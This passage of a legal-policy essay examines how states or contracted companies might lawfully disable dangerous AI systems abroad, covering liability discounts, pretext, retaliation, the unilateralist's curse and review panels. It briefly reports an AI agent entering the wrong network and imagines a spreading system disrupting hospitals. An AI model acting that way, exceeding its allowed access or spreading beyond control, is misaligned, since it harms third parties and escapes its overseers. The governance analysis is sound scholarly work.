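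Police can also get a warrant. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remotely delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked servers in the United States without first telling their owners. For a dangerous AI system, a judge might only need to order its cloud host to suspend the account, so nobody would have to break in. But an American court order does not make it lawful under another country's law to enter a computer there, or amount to that country's consent. If the system runs abroad, the developer's best option is usually to give its evidence to the authorities there and ask them to act.

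The United States has also created a way for companies to hack foreign criminals on the government's behalf. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August, directs the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to run a programme in which vetted American companies spy on, disrupt or destroy criminals' computer systems. Two directors, one from each department, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force. A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits must stop and report it. The memorandum gave the departments sixty days to write the detailed procedures.

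This close supervision answers the objection that the companies would be vigilantes, but it also makes their operations attributable to the United States. Article 8 would cover any operation that officials direct and approve. Article 5 probably applies too, because the contracts let companies take part in law enforcement. If it does, the United States is responsible even when a company goes beyond what officials approved.

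According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, that matters more if the companies use AI agents, which the memorandum does not exclude. An agent that entered the wrong network, as OpenAI's did, could make the United States responsible for a breach that no official wanted. The article proposes realistic testing beforehand, a way to shut the agents down and a narrower list of targets.

The programme would not have helped Hugging Face much. A victim may pass information to a participating company, which can then propose an operation, but the target has to be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime, and OpenAI is American. A foreign developer that accidentally lost control of its model would not obviously qualify as a criminal group, and one that was only training a worrying model would not qualify.

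According to Mondaq, the memorandum purports to give participating companies immunity from federal prosecution but does not shield them from civil claims. Engadget's *US government to allow private companies to carry out cyberattacks* adds that the memorandum doesn't explain what happens if another country charges a company or its employees, and notes that the United States has itself charged foreign hackers.

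### Proposals to let companies hack back

Private hacking back remains illegal in the United States. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* explains that the August memorandum did not change this, because companies may act only with the government's express approval. Japan's new programme likewise gives its powers to officials, not companies.

The most developed American proposal was the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress never passed it. The bill would have let a hacking victim, after notifying the FBI, enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or monitor the attacker. The victim could not have destroyed other people's data on that computer.

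The bill dealt with punishment and compensation separately. It would have given a company and its engineers a defence to criminal charges if they met its conditions, but an American whose computer they entered, even by mistake, could still have sued for damages. The bill could not have bound foreign prosecutors, however, and attackers often work through computers in several countries.

More recently, two Republican congressmen have proposed cyber "privateers", named after the private ships that governments once licensed to attack their enemies. According to KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026), the memorandum does not give companies that power, although supporters of the idea praised the memorandum. A licensed privateer would have more freedom than a contractor who needs approval for each operation. But if the licence gave the privateer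 public authority, the United States would still be responsible under Article 5 for its actions, including any attack that went beyond the licence.

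## How a rule of mitigation could be designed

States that wanted a general rule reducing liability for breaches that prevent a greater harm would have to create one, most likely by treaty. They would need to decide who judges the acting state, how soon, on what proof, and how far to reduce its liability. These choices would affect how governments behave before an emergency as well as what they owe afterwards.

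### The convention on oil spills

States have already made these choices for shipping accidents. In November 1969, after Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, they adopted the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, which has been in force since 1975. Under it, a coastal state may take necessary measures on the high seas to protect its coast, fisheries, tourism or public health when an accident at sea creates a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution.

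Before acting, the coastal state must consult the other states affected, particularly the one whose flag the ship flies. It must also notify the owners and anyone else it knows to have interests at stake, and take account of their views. It may consult independent experts from a list kept by the UN's shipping agency. In extreme urgency it can skip these steps, but it must promptly report what it did.

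The measures must be proportionate. Under Article V, that depends on how large and how probable the threatened damage is, how likely the measures are to work, and how much damage they will cause. If the parties disagree about whether the coastal state went too far, either can demand conciliation and then arbitration. Sloane finds that the general law of necessity lacks this kind of institution.

Under the convention, the coastal state pays only for damage from measures that went beyond what was reasonably necessary. Suppose it burns the leaking oil, worth 3 million euros, and then needlessly sinks the empty ship, worth 9 million. The convention requires it to pay 9 million for the ship but does not require it to pay for the oil. Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility would leave open whether it must pay for the oil.

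The convention permits intervention rather than mitigating its consequences, so a state that stays within its limits has done nothing wrong. Its procedures would still suit a rule of mitigation, but its scope would be harder to apply to AI. It covers ships on the high seas, which are outside every state's territory, whereas data centres are inside a state's territory. It also exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. A similar exemption for AI would protect military projects, which may be the ones that other governments fear most.

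### A clause in a draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI that includes a much broader power to intervene. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and inspectors would monitor large groups of AI chips.

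Under Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", a member may act if there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or intends to do so imminently. The action may be cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips or a military strike. It must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other methods, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The member may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims.

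The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members of the treaty promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions over an action that meets the requirements. Afterwards, the treaty's Executive Council reviews the action and can call for sanctions against a member that acted unnecessarily or disproportionately.

Scher and colleagues explain that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They prefer to state them openly because that strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty include safeguards against misuse. The argument is reasonable, but the safeguards have gaps. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, the two states most able to carry out such an action, so one of them would often be judging itself. The acting state's public statement need not include its evidence.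 Article XII also does not provide for compensation, even when the acting state was wrong.

The clause also applies to states that never joined the treaty or have left it. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that is not a party to it, so such a state could still treat the sabotage as an ordinary breach. A treaty also cannot override the UN Charter's ban on force. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence to justify using force, but that right is hard to extend to a training run that has not harmed anyone.

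Both texts allow the intervention in advance. A rule of mitigation would only reduce the legal consequences of an unlawful intervention, so the size of the reduction matters a great deal.

### How much the acting state should pay

An invented example shows how liability affects the decision to act. A state can disable a system, which would cost the system's owner 10 but might avert a disaster that would cost the world 200, including 50 for the acting state. For now, assume that the action always works and that everyone knows how likely the disaster is.

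For the world as a whole, the action is worthwhile if the expected harm it averts is at least as large as its cost. That is true when the danger is at least 5 percent likely:

200 × 0.05 = 10

But a government that considers only its own country compares its liability with the 50 it would lose. If it has to pay for all the damage, it will not act until the danger reaches 20 percent:

50 × 0.20 = 10

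Between 5 and 20 percent, full liability discourages an action that would benefit the world. At 10 percent, for example, the action averts an expected harm of 20 at a cost of 10, but the acting state would pay 10 to spare itself an expected loss of 5. Different rules move its threshold:

| What the acting state pays | Danger at which it acts |
|---|---|
| All the damage (10) | 20 percent |
| Half the damage (5) | 10 percent |
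| A quarter of the damage (2.5) | 5 percent |
| Nothing | Any danger, however small |
| Everything if the danger was not real, nothing if it was | About 17 percent |

A quarter gives the right threshold because the acting state would suffer a quarter of the disaster's harm, 50 out of 200. In general, the share of the damage a state pays for should equal the share of the averted harm that it would have suffered itself. A state that protects only itself should therefore pay in full, because only the benefit to others justifies the discount. Blum's proposed defence for soldiers similarly does not count lives saved among the soldier's own compatriots.

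Posner and Sykes (2011), in *Efficient Breach of International Law*, argue that some breaches do more good than harm, and that a state that breaks the law should bear the costs it imposes on others but no further punishment. They also explain that governments do too little of what mainly benefits foreigners, which is why states needed a treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A state that must bear the whole cost of acting therefore has too little reason to act when most of the benefit goes abroad.

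Posner and Sykes's main example of a breach with limited consequences is the European Union's ban on hormone-treated beef. The EU kept the ban for more than two decades, although the World Trade Organization had found it unlawful, and accepted retaliation limited to roughly the harm the ban caused. Posner and Sykes think the ban may have benefited European officials more than it harmed officials elsewhere. They acknowledge Joost Pauwelyn's opposing view that, by default, no state should be able to take another's legal rights without its consent, even if it compensates that state.

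Pauwelyn's objection is stronger when the acting state pays less than full compensation. If it pays 2.5 of the 10, the owner, who may have done nothing wrong, would bear the other 7.5 in an ordinary claim. The countries that would have suffered the other three quarters of the disaster could pay it instead, through a common fund. The acting state would still have the right incentive, and an innocent owner would lose nothing. The international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills are a partial precedent. They are financed by companies that receive oil shipped by sea.

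A careless owner should not receive full compensation, because developers would then have less reason to avoid creating the danger. A tribunal could reduce what the fund pays him, but the acting state should still pay its full quarter. If it paid less whenever the owner was careless, it would again have too much reason to intervene.

A discount should depend on the evidence the state had when it acted. The last row of the table shows the results of instead forgiving a state that turns out to be right and charging one that turns out to be wrong. This rule hardly helps with unlikely disasters. If the danger is 5 percent likely, the state will be wrong 19 times out of 20, so it expects to pay almost the full amount. The rule also can't be applied to a training run, because nobody can find out what an unfinished model would have done.

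The acting state's exact share would be just as hard to calculate for a catastrophe that never happened. A treaty could set a fixed fraction instead, which would be less accurate, but governments would know in advance what they would owe.

### Pretext and retaliation

Calculations like these can also support wider permissions. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Posner and Sykes (2005) modelled the use of force against "rogue" states and argued that extending self-defence to pre-emptive force may be proper under certain conditions. The blog post *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004) objects to reasoning about war this way. A perfectly rational decision maker would do best to judge every case separately, but people are not perfectly rational. The simplest assumption in my example is that everyone knows the probability, which leaves out most of the problem.

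The example also assumes that the acting state cares only about the disaster. Suppose it is also racing the system's owner, and delaying the owner is worth 5 to it. If it pays only a quarter of the damage, it gains 5 and pays 2.5, so it will act even if there is no danger. Under full liability, it would act only if the probability of disaster were at least 10 percent. A discount therefore makes it more attractive to act on a pretext, as well as to prevent a real disaster.

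One answer is to take away the acting state's advantage. Brewster (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, explains that remedies meant to deter every breach should remove whatever the lawbreaker gained, while remedies meant to allow efficient breaches need only compensate the victim. A rule of mitigation could combine the two remedies. If the acting state paid its quarter of the damage and also gave up the 5 it gained, its threshold would return to 5 percent. No tribunal could reliably value a lead in AI, but a treaty could require the acting state to pause its own comparable projects for as long as its rival's are out of action.

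Retaliation changes the figures even more. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the target state strikes back and does damage of 100 to the acting state. This adds an expected cost of 10, so the action is worthwhile for the world only if the danger is at least 10 percent likely. The acting state, paying a quarter of the original damage, would wait until 25 percent:

50 × 0.25 = 2.5 + 10

Fear of retaliation can deter a useful action even if liability is low. But it may not deter a frightened government. MIRI's essay on sabotage warns that uncertainty about AI could encourage worst-case thinking and pre-emptive risk-taking.

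The target state has more reason not to retaliate if it can get a quick hearing and certain payment. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, arbitrators can limit how far an injured member retaliates. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the target state would give up retaliation without any promise of payment. A better rule would require the acting state to deposit the full cost of the damage with the tribunal when it acts, and would bar countermeasures only while the money is there. The tribunal would return whatever the acting state did not owe.

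### Ten governments and one false alarm

Even governments with good motives make mistakes, and the risk grows with the number of governments that can act alone. Suppose ten governments independently examine a harmless AI system, and each has a 5 percent chance of judging it dangerous enough to disable. The chance that all ten leave it alone is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 percent. The chance that at least one disables it is therefore about 40 percent:

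1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth is more optimistic and goes ahead. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, much as an auction depends on the highest bid. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winning bidder may well have paid too much.

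Mitigation can make the curse worse, because a smaller error can lead a government to act if its threshold is a 5 percent danger rather than 20 percent. The curse is also a reason not to extend the discount to private companies. If fifty actors could each disable the harmless system, with the same 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic of the group, or let the group decide. A government would allow for this possibility by asking why other capable governments have seen the same danger and done nothing, and a tribunal could ask the same question. The acting state should need a convincing reason for disagreeing if the others had the same evidence and rejected it, but their inaction shows very little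 if they never saw the evidence.

A group can decide without requiring every member's approval. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member can block a decision, as the permanent members of the Security Council can, because one member's mistake can then stop a justified action. If ten governments all had to agree, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of missing a real emergency, they would block a justified action about 40 percent of the time.

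A small panel that decides by majority avoids both problems. If each of three experts has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking the harmless system for a dangerous one, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.7 percent. But the treaty would have to require that every request about the same system go to the same panel. If ten governments could each try a different panel, the chance that at least one panel wrongly approved would rise to about 7 percent. Majority voting also offers little protection if all three experts rely on the same faulty intelligence report.

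A serious objection to this caution, and the main argument of the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They add that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept independent action below the best level. Full liability and fear of retaliation put similar pressure on states today. A treaty that reduces this pressure needs a collective check to replace it.

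### Judges, deadlines and proof

The acting state would need others to decide within days whether a shutdown may begin or continue, but the amount of compensation can wait for a full hearing. A standing panel of technical experts and lawyers could make the first decision and an arbitral tribunal the second. Neither the acting state nor the target state would choose a majority of the members of either body.

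The draft superintelligence treaty has useful deadlines for the quick decision. A member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the Executive Council orders an inspection of a suspected site, the host country must grant access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state that believes its security requires it to act.

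A state that has time to ask the panel but acts without asking should lose the mitigation. In a real emergency, it could act first and immediately notify the panel and the target state, as under the oil spill convention. The shutdown would then have to end after, for example, five days unless the panel extended it. This procedure works only for measures that the acting state can reverse, which is another reason to exclude missile strikes from the rule.

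The standard of proof should separate the size of a risk from the quality of the evidence for it. In the worked example, a 5 percent danger is enough to justify acting, but the acting state should have to prove with good evidence that the danger is that high. It should also have to show that its measure is likely to work. If a shutdown has an even chance of preventing the disaster, it is worthwhile only when the danger reaches 10 percent.

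There may be no good evidence of how likely a new AI model is to cause harm. The draft treaty partly avoids this problem by limiting the computation used in training, so an accuser has to prove how much computing power a developer used instead of predicting what the model will do. But crossing the limit does not show that a model is dangerous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues, which is four times the proposed limit. A breach could justify an inspection or a demand to stop, but a tribunal should require more evidence of danger before it reduces the legal consequences of sabotage.

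Much of the evidence will be secret intelligence, which the acting state could show to the panel's experts in private. A state that refused to do so, concealed its operation or denied that it had broken the law would owe the full amount. Roberts raises the danger that tolerated violations turn into new permissions, and requiring the state to admit its breach publicly would also reduce that danger.

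The two invented AI cases would have different outcomes under such a rule. When the spreading system disrupts hospitals, the acting state could shut down the data centre at once, notify the panel and deposit the money. The tribunal would still declare the shutdown unlawful. In the earlier example, the breach caused a loss of 2 million euros. If the treaty set the acting state's share at a quarter, the state would pay 500,000 euros and the fund would cover the rest, less any deduction for the company's carelessness.

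The acting state would have to ask the panel before interfering with the training run that might become dangerous in six months. The panel could call for an inspection and hear the developer before any interference. If the state sabotaged the run anyway, it would have to pay for all the damage it caused, even if its fears were sincere.
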